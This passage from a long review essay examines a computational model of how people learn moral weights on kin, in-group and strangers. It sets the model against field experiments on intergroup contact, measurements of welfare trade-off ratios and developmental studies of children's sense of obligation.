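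The principle that gains weight depends on who the friend is. In the paper's simulations, a learner from a society that favours kin and in-group formed one new attachment, with a strength of 1. When the friend belonged to her in-group, weight moved from kin to in-group. When he was an outsider in the wider cooperative community, it moved to indirect reciprocity, which covers him without covering every other outsider. When he was outside that community too (a "sinner" in the paper's terms), it moved to the principle of all people, the only one that covered him.

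Someone who loves a saint can copy the saint's weights, but someone who loves a sinner may not want to copy anything, and changes because her principles leave out a person she cares about, whatever that person's own values are. The paper's example is Huckleberry Finn, who grows fond of Jim, a man escaping from slavery, and supposedly widens his principles to include him. But Huck may not have changed his principles, because in Mark Twain's novel he helps Jim while still believing that it is wrong and that he will go to hell for it.

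### Other ways to remove the inconsistency

Huck's case raises a problem for the mechanism, because the utility formula already allows for exceptions. The girl who values her in-group at 0.6, outsiders at 0.1 and one particular outsider at 0.5 can do so indefinitely, and all her choices will follow from her weights and her attachment. She needs to change something only if she also wants her principles to explain all her feelings.

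Even if she wants that, she could satisfy it without valuing any other outsider more. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues describe a father who treats gay people as an out-group and discovers that his own child is gay. He may put less weight on that group boundary and more on people in general. But he could also redraw the boundary to include his child and still exclude other gay people, or his feelings for his child could weaken. For the girl, redrawing the boundary would leave her friend at 0.5 and all other outsiders at 0.1, while weaker feelings for her friend would return everyone's weights to what they were before she met him. The internal alignment score rules out both alternatives because it keeps feelings and group boundaries fixed and lets only the weights change.

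The paper grants that people may also fail to notice the inconsistency, or ignore it to protect their self-image. It also grants that some people see no inconsistency, because they think different kinds of people should have different positions and rights, and that this is compatible with loving someone in a lower position. It suggests that people may need to experience an inconsistency repeatedly before they revise anything, and that novels such as *Uncle Tom's Cabin* may help by giving readers that repeated experience.

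### Change over generations

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues linked these steps across generations to see how a society's weights might change. New learners watched the choices of the previous generation, mostly those of their own kin and in-group, and inferred the weights behind them. They then set their own weights by both kinds of alignment and became the adults whom the next generation watched. The first generation had high weights on kin and in-group and very low weights on all people and indirect reciprocity. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues call the last two "impartial", although indirect reciprocity still favours members of the cooperative community over outsiders.

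In each generation, 5%, 15% or 25% of agents formed an attachment to someone besides their caregiver. In one set of simulations, these attachments were random. At 5% the society hardly changed. At 15% it shifted completely to the broader principles, but only after many generations, and at 25% the broader principles dominated after three generations. In a second set, agents were more likely to become attached to people they dealt with often. At 5% almost nothing changed, and even at 25% the broader principles took about ten generations to overtake the kin and in-group principles.

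The number of friendships between the groups probably accounts for much of this difference. In a society of 20, a rate of 25% means five new friendships per generation. If the program picks friends at random, about half of these, two or three, will be with members of the other group. By Kleiman-Weiner's figures, only about 13% of the decisions the learner saw in the earlier simulation of inference came from the other group. If friendships followed the same proportions, there would be about 0.65 between the groups per generation, or roughly two every three generations.

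When the researchers switched off internal alignment, the society changed little or not at all, however many attachments its members formed. This is because, under the averaging formula, a learner attached to an outsider copies his weights, and he too puts most of his weight on kin and in-group. She applies the in-group weight she copies to her own group, not his, so befriending him can leave her as partial as before.

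An exemplar could change a society's weights without any friendships across groups. When an exemplar with broad concern appeared in a society with narrow concern, the weights shifted within a single generation, and they shifted further if the exemplar influenced 75% of agents rather than 25%. The shift lasted into later generations, but it kept growing only if the exemplar continued to influence people after death, as might happen when people retell a saint's life. Otherwise, the paper suggests, the shift might eventually disappear.

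Three generations is perhaps 75 years, which is slow compared with some of the changes the model was meant to explain. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues cite attitudes to same-sex marriage, which changed within a few generations or even one. Their simulated agents set their weights once and keep them, so a society whose adults keep revising their weights could change faster. The researchers also ask why attitudes towards some groups, such as women and gay people, have changed faster than attitudes towards other races, religions and nationalities. For gay people, the contrast between the two sets of simulations offers a plausible answer. Gay children are born into families of every kind, so attachments to them are spread almost at random, whereas members of different religions or nations often live apart.

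Women's rights are a harder case. Men loved their mothers, wives and daughters for centuries in societies that gave women few rights, so a lack of attachment cannot explain why those rights were denied. If internal alignment contributed to the later expansion of women's rights, something else must have made people see their attachments as a reason to revise their principles.

### The moral ratchet

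Another simulation started with a society that already had broad concern and gave its members new attachments in proportion to contact, so most of the new friends were kin or in-group members. The average weights barely changed. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues therefore propose a "moral ratchet", in which a society can widen its concern by making friends across groups but does not narrow it again by making friends within them. They explain that a principle of valuing everybody already covers friends in one's own group, so these friendships create no inconsistency.

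This explanation does not quite match their formula, in which any attachment opens a gap as large as the attachment itself. Consider a girl with no weight on her in-group and 0.6 on all people, who knows nine members of her in-group and some outsiders. If she forms an attachment of 0.4 to one of the nine, the best fit raises her weight on the in-group from 0 to about 0.04. Her weight on all people stays at 0.6, because that still fits everyone she has no special feelings about. If she then rescales her weights to sum to one, it falls to about 0.57. The asymmetry is real, since making a friend outside the in-group lowers the weight on the in-group, while making a friend inside it barely lowers the weight on all people. But that second effect is not zero, and it could be larger, for example in a group whose members all grow fonder of one another.

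The more serious limitation is that the ratchet simulation contained only positive attachments. The girl in the earlier example started with a weight of 0.5 on her in-group and 0.1 on all people, and the two weights swapped after she befriended the only outsider she knew. If she comes to hate him, with an attachment of −0.4, she values him at 0.1 and her in-group still at 0.6. The best fit then takes her straight back to 0.5 on the in-group and 0.1 on all people.

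The paper's simulation of hatred gives a similar result. Everybody in the society had broad concern, so the learner could not have picked up narrow weights from others. When she came to hate a member of her in-group (an attachment of −1), her weights narrowed to kin and direct reciprocity. When she hated an outsider in the cooperative community, she moved weight from all people to her in-group, and when she hated an outsider with no place in that community, she put less weight on valuing everyone. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues give the example of a crime victim who turns against the offender's whole group. The simulation followed only one individual, so it does not show how far hatred would spread through a society. But a ratchet that one bad experience can reverse in an individual gives a society little protection, and it would not stop a demagogue, who works through external alignment.

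Whether concern widens therefore depends on the mix of good and bad experiences people have with one another. The simulations take that mix as given, but it may not usually be favourable. Mousa (2020), in *Building social cohesion between Christians and Muslims through soccer in post-ISIS Iraq*, notes that contact is more likely to be negative between groups in conflict, and that negative contact has a disproportionate effect on prejudice.

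### Field experiments on friendship and strangers

If internal alignment works as described, warmth towards a few outsiders should benefit others whom the learner has never met. Social scientists have tested a closely related idea, the contact hypothesis, which the psychologist Gordon Allport set out in 1954. It holds that contact between members of different groups reduces prejudice when they meet as equals and cooperate towards a common goal with the support of the authorities. Pettigrew and Tropp (2006), in *A meta-analytic test of intergroup contact theory*, combined 515 studies and concluded that contact typically reduces prejudice, and that the effect typically extends to the whole out-group. However, few of those studies assigned people to contact at random, and later experiments have given weaker support to the finding that the effect extends to the whole out-group.

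Mousa studied Christian amateur football players in northern Iraq whom the Islamic State had driven from their homes. Many believed their Muslim neighbours had been complicit. She recruited 42 Christian teams for two-month leagues and gave each team three extra players, randomly assigning Muslims to some teams and fellow Christians to the others.

Christians with Muslim teammates were 26 percentage points more likely to vote for a Muslim from another team in the league to receive a sportsmanship prize, and 13 points more likely to say they would join a mixed team next season. Six months later they were 49 points more likely to train with Muslims regularly. But Mousa found no detectable effect on how they behaved towards Muslims outside the league. They were no more likely to come to a mixed dinner with families and friends, or to use an $8 voucher at a restaurant in Mosul, a mostly Muslim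 city a 40-minute drive away. They also did not become more comfortable with the idea of Muslim neighbours.

A vote is free, but a trip to Mosul takes time and fuel and may be frightening, so a small increase in concern for Muslims in general might not have been enough to make anyone go. The most informative measure for a theory of welfare trade-offs is probably a less demanding choice, in which players could donate their $1 survey payment either to a Christian organization, usually their own church, or to a neutral charity that helped both Muslims and Christians. Having Muslim teammates made no detectable difference to that choice either.

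The results look as if the players treated the Muslims they met as exceptions, but the prize went to someone from another team, so the change reached at least some Muslims who had never been their teammates. If the players came to see the league as a cooperative community, this could fit the simulation in which friendship with an outsider from such a community moves weight to indirect reciprocity. Other explanations don't involve weights. For example, players may have learned that Muslims make good teammates and wanted to play with them again, which would change what they expect from training together but not how much they care about anyone's welfare.

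Players on mixed teams also agreed more strongly with statements about national unity, especially that ethnic and religious divisions are arbitrary. They may have begun to see all Iraqis as part of their group, though this did not extend to wanting Muslim neighbours. In a comparison that Mousa had not planned as a main test, playing on a mixed team that reached the final did increase tolerance towards Muslim strangers. She suggests that it may take an exceptionally good experience to overcome what people went through in the war.

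The kind of contact mattered in India too. Lowe (2021), in *Types of Contact*, randomly assigned men from different castes to cricket leagues or to a control group, and varied the castes of their teammates and opponents. Men with teammates from other castes made more friends across castes, traded more efficiently and favoured their own caste less. Playing against men from other castes generally reduced dealings across castes and made trade less efficient. The fall in favouritism is encouraging for internal alignment because it is closer than a new friendship to a change in the weight on the in-group. The same league can produce both positive and negative attachments, although on balance taking part reduced the differences between castes.

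Published trials may overstate the benefits of contact if researchers publish only their successes. Lowe (2025), in *Has Intergroup Contact Delivered?*, therefore combined 41 experiments whose designers had registered their main outcomes in advance, with 39,623 participants in 23 countries. The average effect of contact was 0.08 standard deviations, about enough to raise the share of people who behave tolerantly from 50% to 54%. When contact was combined with something else, such as training, the effect was 0.13. Pettigrew and Tropp had found a much larger average effect of 0.43. Within the 41 experiments, the effects on attitudes and behaviour towards the out-group in general were significantly weaker than the effects on relationships with the people participants had met. In-person programmes that met all of Allport's conditions did no better than the rest.

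These findings count against the idea that one friend is usually enough to change how a person treats a whole group, but not against internal alignment in general. The formula predicts small effects for people who already know many outsiders. If a Christian player knows 100 Muslims and forms attachments of 0.4 to three new teammates, his weight on all people rises by only 3 × 0.4 / 100 = 0.012 in one update. No experiment of this size could detect that change. It would matter only if such changes accumulated over years or generations, and experiments lasting a few months cannot test whether they do. Most of the trials also involved little contact. In half of those that Lowe reviewed, participants met just one member of the other group, and the median programme provided one hour of contact.

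If the player formed an attachment to every Muslim he knew, the same arithmetic would raise his weight on all people by the full 0.4. Making many friends should therefore raise his weight on strangers more than making one close friend. Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) compared the two kinds of contact in a field experiment in India. According to the notes for the podcast episode *Can contact between groups reduce prejudice?*, meeting many members of another group corrected people's false beliefs about it, while spending a long time with one member built social and economic ties. The effects of neither kind of contact generalised fully.

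## Measurements of adults' trade-offs

A learner can infer an adult's weights only if the adult's choices follow fairly stable weights. Researchers have looked for such weights mostly by asking people to choose between money for themselves and money for somebody they know. The money is usually imaginary. Other studies have used pain instead of money, or asked people to judge somebody else's choice, and their results are harder to reconcile with a single set of weights.

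### How generosity falls with social distance

Social discounting is the fall in what a person will give up for someone else as the social distance between them grows. Most studies of it follow a method that the psychologists Bryan Jones and Howard Rachlin used in 2006. A participant imagines a list of 100 people, from the friend or relative closest to her at number 1 to an acquaintance at number 100. For people at several positions on the list, she chooses between an amount for herself alone and $75 each for herself and the other person. *Differential relationships between discount rates and health behaviors in an ethnically diverse college sample* describes a version in which the amount for herself alone starts at $155 and falls in steps of $10. If she takes $135 for herself but shares when the amount drops to $125, she has refused to give up $60 and agreed to give up $50, so the researchers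 put her limit at $55.

Jones and Rachlin found that the limit falls steeply over the first few positions and then more slowly. According to *Quantitative Cross-Cultural Similarities and Differences in Social Discounting for Gains and Losses*, this curve fitted their data better than an exponential one:

v = V / (1 + kN)

N is the person's position on the list, v is the most the participant will give up for that person, V is what she would give up at a distance of zero, and k is how fast her generosity falls. If V is $75 and k is 0.05, she will give up 75 / 1.5 = $50 for person 10 and 75 / 6 = $12.50 for person 100. An exponential curve loses the same proportion at every step. If it also starts at $75 and passes through $50 at person 10, the two curves compare like this:

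| Position on the list | Hyperbolic curve | Exponential curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $71.40 | $72.00 |
| 10 | $50.00 | $50.00 |
| 50 | $21.40 | $9.90 |
| 100 | $12.50 | $1.30 |

The choice of curve hardly affects how she treats her close friends, but it does affect how she treats the people at the far end of the list. She gives them some weight under the hyperbolic curve and almost none under the exponential one.

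Like Chen and colleagues' intimacy scale, the curve represents closeness as a matter of degree, whereas in the 2017 model a person is either kin or not. The curve also needs only one number, k, to describe how someone's generosity falls as closeness decreases. But the participant ranks people herself, and a learner watching her would have to infer that ranking. The curve also doesn't explain why someone is ranked number 5. A sister or an old friend could be there, and the learner would need to know which tie mattered before it could predict how the participant would treat a new brother-in-law.

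The curve describes groups better than individuals, so a learner who relied on a group's curve to predict one person's choices would do badly. In *Social Discounting under Risk*, the curve fitted the average amounts almost perfectly, with a squared correlation above 0.99. When the choices involved no risk, the value of k that fitted these averages was 0.044, but the average of the participants' own values was 0.105. At position 20, generosity falls to 53% of its original level with the first value and to 32% with the second. A minority of participants whose generosity fell very fast probably raised the average k.

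The same person's k may also vary with the choice. Participants in that experiment discounted others less when the choices involved risk. *Delaying rewards has greater effect on altruism when the beneficiary is socially distant* confirms earlier findings that generosity falls more slowly with distance when the sums are small. In the 2017 model, raising all the stakes in proportion cannot change which option an agent prefers, but these results suggest that it sometimes changes which option real people prefer.

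### The welfare trade-off ratio

The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, with several colleagues, proposed that the mind combines everything it knows about another person, such as kinship, generosity and strength, into a welfare trade-off ratio. This ratio is how much one unit of that person's welfare counts compared with one unit of one's own. Someone with a ratio of 0.5 towards a friend would give up at most $5 for the friend to get $10.

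*Cognitive foundations for helping and harming others* (Delton, Jaeggi and colleagues, 2023) measured the ratio by varying the price of helping. In one series of questions, a student chose between $75 for a friend and an amount for himself that ranged from $109 down to a loss of $26. A student who gives up $49 but keeps $64 has a ratio between 49/75 and 64/75, and is scored at the midpoint, 0.75. Each student answered six series of ten questions about a close friend and the same sixty questions about an acquaintance.

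The 167 American students completed 83% to 88% of series without a contradiction, such as giving up $64 but refusing to give up $49. The 131 Argentine students did so in about 69% of series. Someone answering at random would have a 1.1% chance of completing a series without a contradiction. Shuffling all sixty questions made little difference, so the students cannot have been consistent just by reading down a column and switching once. The Americans' average ratio was 0.62 for a friend and 0.34 for an acquaintance, and the Argentines' was 0.75 and 0.50. The gap between friend and acquaintance was about 0.9 standard deviations in both countries, a large effect.

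These ratios can be expressed in the terms of the 2017 model. The woman in the worked example had a ratio of 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75 towards her in-group relative. Her ratio towards an unrelated member of her group was 0.12 / 0.4 = 0.3, close to the American students' average for an acquaintance. Each ratio is the total weight that the principles produce for the other person, divided by the weight on self. The experiment shows that people have usable totals, which a learner would need as data, but it does not show whether six principles or some other set produces them.

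It also leaves open how long a ratio lasts, since the students answered everything in one sitting. Qi, Vul and Powell (2025), in *An accurate and efficient measure of welfare tradeoff ratios*, have the same limitation, although their method makes repeated measurement much easier. They give the participant a slider with positions x from −2 to 2. At each position, she receives 70 − 11.25x² and the other person receives 50 + 22.5x. If her ratio is λ (lambda), her utility is

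u = 70 − 11.25x² + λ × (50 + 22.5x)

and it is highest where x = λ. So the position she chooses is her ratio. At 0 she takes the most she can get, 70, and the other person gets 50. At 1 she gives up 11.25 so that the other person gains 22.5, and at −1 she gives up 11.25 so that the other person loses 22.5.

In the first experiment, 30 American participants used the slider for ten people they knew, including two adversaries. Two readings for the same person correlated at 0.86. The average ratio fell from 0.86 for the closest person to −0.86 for the most distant, so many participants were willing to pay to hurt someone. In the 2017 model, only a negative attachment could produce a ratio below zero. The simulated learner ignored other people's attachments, so it would have misread these choices.

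In Delton and colleagues' theory, the mind computes the ratio for a particular person at a particular moment, taking account of what is at stake and who is watching, so they do not expect it to be fixed. If they are right, a learner would have to infer whatever stable rule turns kinship, past favours and the presence of an audience into a ratio.

### Where distance makes no difference

Delton and colleagues also tested 73 Shuar, an Indigenous people of the Ecuadorian Amazon who live largely by gardening, fishing and hunting. Most of the participants had little or no training in mathematics. They answered 15 questions in mixed order about each of three people, a friend, a sibling and an acquaintance. Their answers were perfectly consistent for 25% of friends, 41% of siblings and 41% of acquaintances, compared with the 0.05% expected from guessing. But their average ratio was about 0.45 for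 all three. In a smaller study that used bags of rice instead of money, 23 Tsimane people in Bolivia did distinguish between recipients.

Tiokhin, Hackman and colleagues (2019) found a similar result using a social discounting task adapted for poor communities with low literacy. They found no independent effect of social distance on generosity in Bangladesh or Indonesia, but did find one among Americans.

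A Shuar acquaintance may not be very distant. In one large village, the average resident was related to 47% of the others, and people who will be neighbours for life have reasons to treat each other well. The Shuar answers also varied more than the students', which could hide a small difference, although not one as large as the students showed. Delton and colleagues report that households share a limited amount of food with a few closely related households, and manioc beer with any visitor. The Shuar therefore favour close relatives with some goods, which a question about dollars may not reveal. Because the ratios come from choices about imaginary money, they don't establish that the Shuar think they owe a sister no more than an acquaintance.

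### Reading another person's ratio from two choices

*Rational inferences about social valuation* (Quillien, Tooby and Cosmides, 2023) examines how well people can infer such a ratio from very little evidence. Participants saw each of ten partners choose twice between money for the partner and money for the participant, then estimated how likely each partner was to give in five further choices. The researchers compared these estimates with those of a Bayesian model in which every partner has a ratio and applies it with some error.

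They designed the partners so that adding up gains and losses would not help. All five generous partners gave up $14 in total, and all but one, because of an arithmetic slip, gave the participant $125 in total. All five selfish partners gained $60 in total at a cost of $35 to the participant. The partners differed only in how much their choices revealed:

| Partner | More revealing choice | Ratio the model inferred |
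|---|---|---|
| A | Gave up $29 so that the participant got $29 | 1.53 |
| E | Gave up $5 so that the participant got $35 | 1.04 |
| F | Kept $50 when the participant could have had $29 | 0.36 |
| J | Kept $1 when the participant could have had $35 | −0.49 |

Participants' average estimates correlated with the model's at 0.98 among 63 people online and 0.99 among 67 students. For the typical individual in the online group, the correlation was 0.86. Participants gave less extreme estimates than the model did, but they clearly distinguished between partners who had given the same total.

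The participants saw only two choices, far fewer than the 25 or so per agent in the smallest data set that Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues gave their simulated learner. Their task was much easier, with one number to infer instead of six weights, but they also started with expectations. Before seeing any choices, the students expected an acquaintance's ratio towards them to be about 0.55, higher than the 0.34 that Delton and colleagues measured at the same university, where students reported what they would give up for an acquaintance. The Bayesian model also predicted people's answers better when it started from their expectations than from data on how people really play. A learner that starts with an overly generous picture of others will correct it as it sees more choices, but after only two, its estimate still depends heavily on the starting point.

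The close match shows that people reason coherently from their assumptions. The study could not test whether their predictions would be accurate for real people, because the partners were computer-generated, as participants knew, and there were no later choices by real people to check the predictions against. All the participants lived in the United States.

Participants were also angrier with partners whose choices implied a lower ratio, even when the total cost to them was the same. They were angrier with partner J, who kept one dollar, than with partner F, who kept fifty. Gratitude toward the generous partners hardly varied, perhaps because most ratings were near the top of the scale. A child watching her family can therefore learn more about what people expect of each other from their anger than from the size of the loss. If her aunt is furious over a small slight but calm about an expensive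 accident, the child can infer that her aunt is reacting to how little the offender seemed to care.

### Pain, inequality and real money

The ratio is very different when people trade money against pain. Yu, Siegel and Crockett (2018), in *Modeling Morality in 3‐D*, review experiments in which participants could earn money by accepting electric shocks to themselves or to an anonymous stranger. On average, people wanted more money to shock the stranger than to receive the same shocks themselves, and would pay more to spare the stranger than themselves. *Social discounting of pain* adds that people will even accept pain to spare an anonymous person they will never meet again, which is the opposite of what a social discounting curve predicts.

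A learner who saw only the choices in the shock experiments would conclude that strangers count for more than oneself, and one who saw only gifts of money would conclude that they count for much less. Both would be wrong if the people in the shock experiments mainly disliked profiting from harm, and Yu and colleagues report brain-imaging evidence that they did. In the people who most favoured the stranger, the dorsal striatum, a reward area, responded more weakly to money earned by shocking him, and no brain area responded to his pain in a way that matched their choices. If this explanation is right, their choices reflect something closer to Nagel's deontological reasons, or to the penalty for forbidden acts in the appendix to the 2017 paper, than to a weight on welfare.

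People's dislike of inequality also distorts the measurement. In Qi and colleagues' third experiment, 76 participants used three sliders to divide imaginary money with a named victim of the 2023 Maui wildfires. Their average ratio was 1.93 when they always had more than the victim and 0.93 when the victim always had more, although the victim's need and the participants' feelings were the same in both cases. Qi and colleagues recommend using several sliders and estimating the dislike of inequality separately. The original social discounting task has the same problem because its generous option is always an equal split.

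The same participants then divided a real $2 between themselves and a fund for the victims. Their imaginary generosity, measured on the slider that allowed either side to come out ahead, correlated with their donations at 0.45. This is good evidence that the imaginary choices measure something real, but they account for only about a fifth of the variation in donations. The stakes were also very small. Nobody in these experiments gave up a job, a year of evenings or a place at a good school, and the largest duties to family usually require sacrifices like these.

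Money is also an imperfect measure of welfare. Calculating a ratio assumes that a dollar does as much good to the other person as to oneself. If a student's friend is much poorer than she is, part of her generosity reflects his need. Money for her husband may also be money for her, and a friend may return the favour. These tasks can measure, in dollars, how much better people treat some recipients than others, but they cannot separate concern for the recipient from need, shared finances or expected repayment.

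### What people approve and what they think obligatory

*What We Owe to Family* (McManus, Kleiman-Weiner and Young, 2020) asked American participants to judge other people's choices, whereas the evidence so far has been about what people would do themselves. In one story, John sees someone moving into a flat down the hall and helps her with the furniture. She is either a stranger or a cousin he has not seen or spoken to in years. In another version, both are moving in and he helps only one of them. In a third, only one of them is moving in, and he stays at home playing video games instead of helping.

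In the first two studies, with 209 and 193 participants, people gave John slightly more credit for helping a stranger than for helping his cousin when nobody else needed help (effects of 0.17 and 0.25 standard deviations). When both needed help, they preferred him to help his cousin (0.38 and 0.35). The fourth study, with 305 participants, also asked how far he had fulfilled or violated an obligation. The average ratings, on scales from 1 to 9, were:

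| What he did | Moral goodness: stranger | Moral goodness: cousin | Obligation fulfilled: stranger | Obligation fulfilled: cousin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helped the only person in need | 7.73 | 7.63 | 6.52 | 6.89 |
| Helped one instead of the other | 5.80 | 6.35 | 5.20 | 6.27 |
| Failed to help the only person in need | 4.80 | 4.28 | 4.88 | 4.30 |

The "stranger" and "cousin" columns refer to the person he helped or, in the last row, failed to help. The small difference in moral goodness in the first row is not statistically significant. The extra credit for helping a stranger did not appear in any of the last three studies individually, only when McManus and colleagues pooled all five. The preference for helping the cousin when both needed help appeared every time in ordinary situations like this one.

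Praise is therefore a poor guide to how much weight people give to family and strangers. People seem to admire John for helping a stranger because they think he owed the stranger less than he owed his cousin. A child who heard them praise that help, and take it for granted when he helped his cousin, might wrongly conclude that strangers matter more. She would learn more from criticism, since people thought worse of John for neglecting his cousin than for neglecting a stranger. She would learn most from cases in which he had to choose between them. The 2017 model treats praise and blame as evidence of the speaker's values, but a learner can use that evidence correctly only if she already knows that people praise those who do more than they owe.

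Approval also depends on more than obligation. When John helped the stranger instead of his cousin, participants still rated him above the middle of the scale for moral goodness. They rated him about 1.5 points higher than when he helped nobody, although his cousin went without help in both cases. Participants thought helping the stranger was the less good choice, but most did not seem to think John was a bad man for it.

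In this story the two people needed the same help. Law, Campbell and Gaesser (2022) looked at cases in which helping a socially distant person would do more good. People still found such help less acceptable when it meant not helping somebody closer. This is consistent with people giving close relationships a lot of weight, but they might not give them the same weight in their own choices. Yu and colleagues point out that researchers have usually measured choices and judgments with quite different tasks, so when someone judges by one standard and acts by another, it is hard to tell whether they are a hypocrite or have just answered two different questions. They describe a study that used electric shocks to measure both. People blamed a person more when the person caused more pain and less when the person earned more money by it, much as they weighed pain against money in their own choices.

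### Roles that require impartiality

The ranking of kin over strangers can also reverse. In the fifth study by McManus and colleagues, half of the 388 participants read stories about people whose roles require them to be impartial. In one story, a professor named Debbie gets emails from two students who want advice about graduate school, but she has time to meet only one. One student is a stranger and the other is her cousin's daughter. Participants thought better of Debbie if she met the stranger, and thought she had better fulfilled her obligation. If only one student wrote and Debbie refused to meet her, whether the student was family made no detectable difference to participants' judgments.

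In the ordinary stories, adding a second person who needed help shifted the comparison by 0.94 points on a seven-point scale in favour of those who helped their relative. In the stories about impartial roles, it shifted the comparison by only 0.05 points, and those who helped the stranger were rated higher throughout. Each participant read only one kind of story, so none compared Debbie with John.

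As with the school chaperone, no single weight on kin can fit both sets of judgments. Suppose the woman in the worked example is a professor. At home, she counts an in-group relative 2.5 times as much as an unrelated member of her group, but in her office she treats the two alike. A learner that observed her in both places but ignored the setting would infer a weight between 1 and 2.5, so it would predict too little favouritism at home and too much at work. To predict her choices in both places, it would have to learn which roles call for impartiality.

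In the hiring case, two societies could put the same weight on a brother and disagree only about whether a government post is a role like Debbie's. People in both would make similar choices at home, and only their choices and judgments about officials would reveal the difference. McManus and colleagues recruited all their participants in the United States, so their results show which roles some Americans treat like Debbie's. A learner elsewhere would have to find out which roles its own neighbours treat that way.

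## Experiments on how children and adults acquire trade-offs

Children have to learn who is related to whom, whereas the simulated learner in the 2017 model was given this information from the start. They also have to learn what relatives, friends and strangers owe one another where they live, and come to care about these people roughly in proportion to those obligations. Psychologists have studied these steps separately, in participants ranging from six-month-old babies to adults.

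### What infants infer about who cares for whom

Ashley Thomas and colleagues, in *Early concepts of intimacy* (2022), proposed that babies treat shared saliva as a sign of a close relationship. Ciftci, Kominsky and Csibra (2025), in *Do infants use cues of saliva-sharing to infer close relationships?*, describe the main experiment, in which twenty infants aged 8.5 to 10 months watched videos of a puppet with two women. One woman put a slice of orange in her own mouth, then in the puppet's, then back in her own. The other rolled a ball back and forth with the puppet. The puppet then sat between them and began to cry. Sixteen infants looked first at the woman who had shared the orange, and on average the infants spent 67% of their looking time on her, presumably because they expected her to comfort the puppet. When the women later played peek-a-boo, the infants looked at both about equally,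 so they did not simply like one of them better.

*Infants Infer Social Relationships Between Individuals Who Engage in Imitative Social Interactions* reports that, in other tests in the series, the infants did not expect the woman to respond when somebody she had not shared with was in distress, or when her partner only asked for a ball. Children aged 5 to 7 thought that licking the same food was a sign of a nuclear family, but that friends were as likely as relatives to share toys or food they could divide.

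Ciftci and colleagues repeated the main experiment in an Austrian laboratory with 50 infants of the same age. Only 29 (58%) looked first at the woman who had shared the orange, which is close to chance. But the infants spent 59% of their looking time on her, reliably more than half. The effect is therefore probably real, though about half as large as in the original experiment. The researchers point out that the infants may have responded to the feeding rather than the saliva. A child could use either cue to work out who is close to whom, since parents both feed their children and share saliva with them.

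A child can learn from these cues which relationships exist, but not how much anybody's welfare counts. Lindsey Powell proposed a more direct link in *Adopted Utility Calculus* (2022). In her account, infants first understand affiliation as one individual consistently taking on another's goals and needs. This is close to the recursive utility of the 2017 model, as an observer would see it. A baby who saw a woman repeatedly give up her own comfort to soothe a puppet would conclude that the woman cared about the puppet's welfare, and could learn later whether to call the two relatives or friends. The orange experiment does not establish this, because babies might have noticed at home that the people who share food with them also comfort them. Ciftci and colleagues found no link between the infants' looking and their parents' reports of saliva sharing at home, but 48 families are too few to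 rule one out.

The 2017 model also draws on studies that concluded that babies prefer individuals who help others. *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants* (Hamlin, 2015) describes the original 2007 experiment, in which a puppet struggled to climb a hill while one character pushed it up and another pushed it down. Infants of 6 and 10 months tended to reach for the helper. Critics argued that the babies liked whichever character they associated with the climber's bouncing. Hamlin responded with further experiments, in which the babies' preference depended on whether the climber looked towards its goal.

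Several other teams have failed to find the preference. Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues (2015), in *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers*, twice failed to repeat a study in which 75% of 9-month-olds had chosen a puppet that helped open a box. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, had detailed advice from Hamlin on procedure, but only 16 of their 32 infants reached for the helper. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* lists five papers with failed replications, including both of these, yet reports that 11-month-olds did look longer at a helper than at a hinderer, possibly because looking time is less noisy than a reach, which gives only one yes-or-no result per baby. First looks and looking times differed in the same way in the orange experiment.

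It is therefore unsafe to assume that babies favour helpers from the start. Such a preference would have provided an early basis for a principle like indirect reciprocity. The rest of the model does not need this assumption, because a learner can work out whom a person cares about without liking that person for it.

### Whether duty starts broad or narrow

A baby may expect a mother to comfort her child without understanding that the mother ought to. Psychologists have tested ideas about duty in older children. *Children's and Adults' Reasoning about Prosocial Obligations in Relational Contexts*, a 2019 conference abstract, covers four studies with 331 children and 171 adults. In the first study, participants judged people who had refused to help. Marshall and Wilks (2024), summarizing this line of research in *Does Distance Matter?*, report that younger children take relationships into account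 when they predict who will help, but much less when they say who has to.

In *How development and culture shape intuitions about prosocial obligations*, Marshall, Gollwitzer and colleagues (2022) asked 1,140 children (about 5 to 10 years old) and adults in the United States, Germany, Japan, India and Uganda whether parents, friends and strangers were obliged to help someone in need. The younger children generally said that all three were. Older children and adults drew more distinctions between them. People in Japan, India and Uganda saw obligations as broader than people in Germany and the United States did.

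Marshall and Wilks describe an older survey with similar results. Indian students felt a greater responsibility than American students to donate bone marrow, whether the patient was a cousin, a stranger in the same town or a stranger on the other side of the world. Both groups felt less responsible for the distant stranger than for the local one.

The results fit better with children starting from a broad duty and learning its local limits than with all children starting from the adult American view that strangers owe each other little. That starting point would make the younger children's answers hard to explain. Age differences alone cannot show that children learn these limits, because children might also draw finer distinctions simply as their reasoning matures. Maturation is a less plausible explanation for the differences between countries.

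Marshall and Wilks then looked at duties between strangers, in two experiments with 207 American children aged 5 to 9 and 194 adults. Participants saw pairs of people who did not know each other and lived either within walking distance or a plane journey apart. If one needed help and the other could give it, would the other have to? The estimated shares of "yes" answers were:

| Where the other person lived | Younger children | Older children | Adults |
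|---|---|---|---|
| Near (first experiment) | 41% | 16% | 5% |
| Far (first experiment) | 26% | 3% | 1% |
| Near (second experiment) | 65% | 45% | 15% |
| Far (second experiment) | 53% | 12% | 4% |

Marshall and Wilks conclude that children come to care more about physical distance as they grow up. This is true if one compares odds, as they do. In the first experiment, the odds of a "yes" fell by about half from near to far among the younger children, and by more than four-fifths among adults. But the share of "yes" answers fell by 15 percentage points among the younger children and by only 4 among adults, since hardly any adults said "yes" at either distance. The clearest change with age is that people become less willing to say that a stranger *has to* help anybody.

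The younger children also showed some partiality. In the second experiment, the researchers divided the characters into two invented groups, the Prembalts and the Strizzers, with different shirts, food and games. The younger children said a character had to help a member of the same group in about 67% of their answers, but a member of the other group in only 43%. In the first experiment, where the characters had different tastes but did not belong to named groups, the younger children made no clear distinction. So their broad sense of duty may already favour the in-group once the groups are pointed out to them.

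Marshall, Wilks and colleagues (2025) argue in *When development constricts our moral circle* that moral concern shrinks with age in several domains, although many people assume that it starts with the family and gradually spreads to strangers. Younger children are more likely than older children and adults to think that strangers, people far away and animals deserve help or protection. Yet Duke University reports that in a study in five societies, younger children tended to put themselves first when sharing sweets in experimental games.

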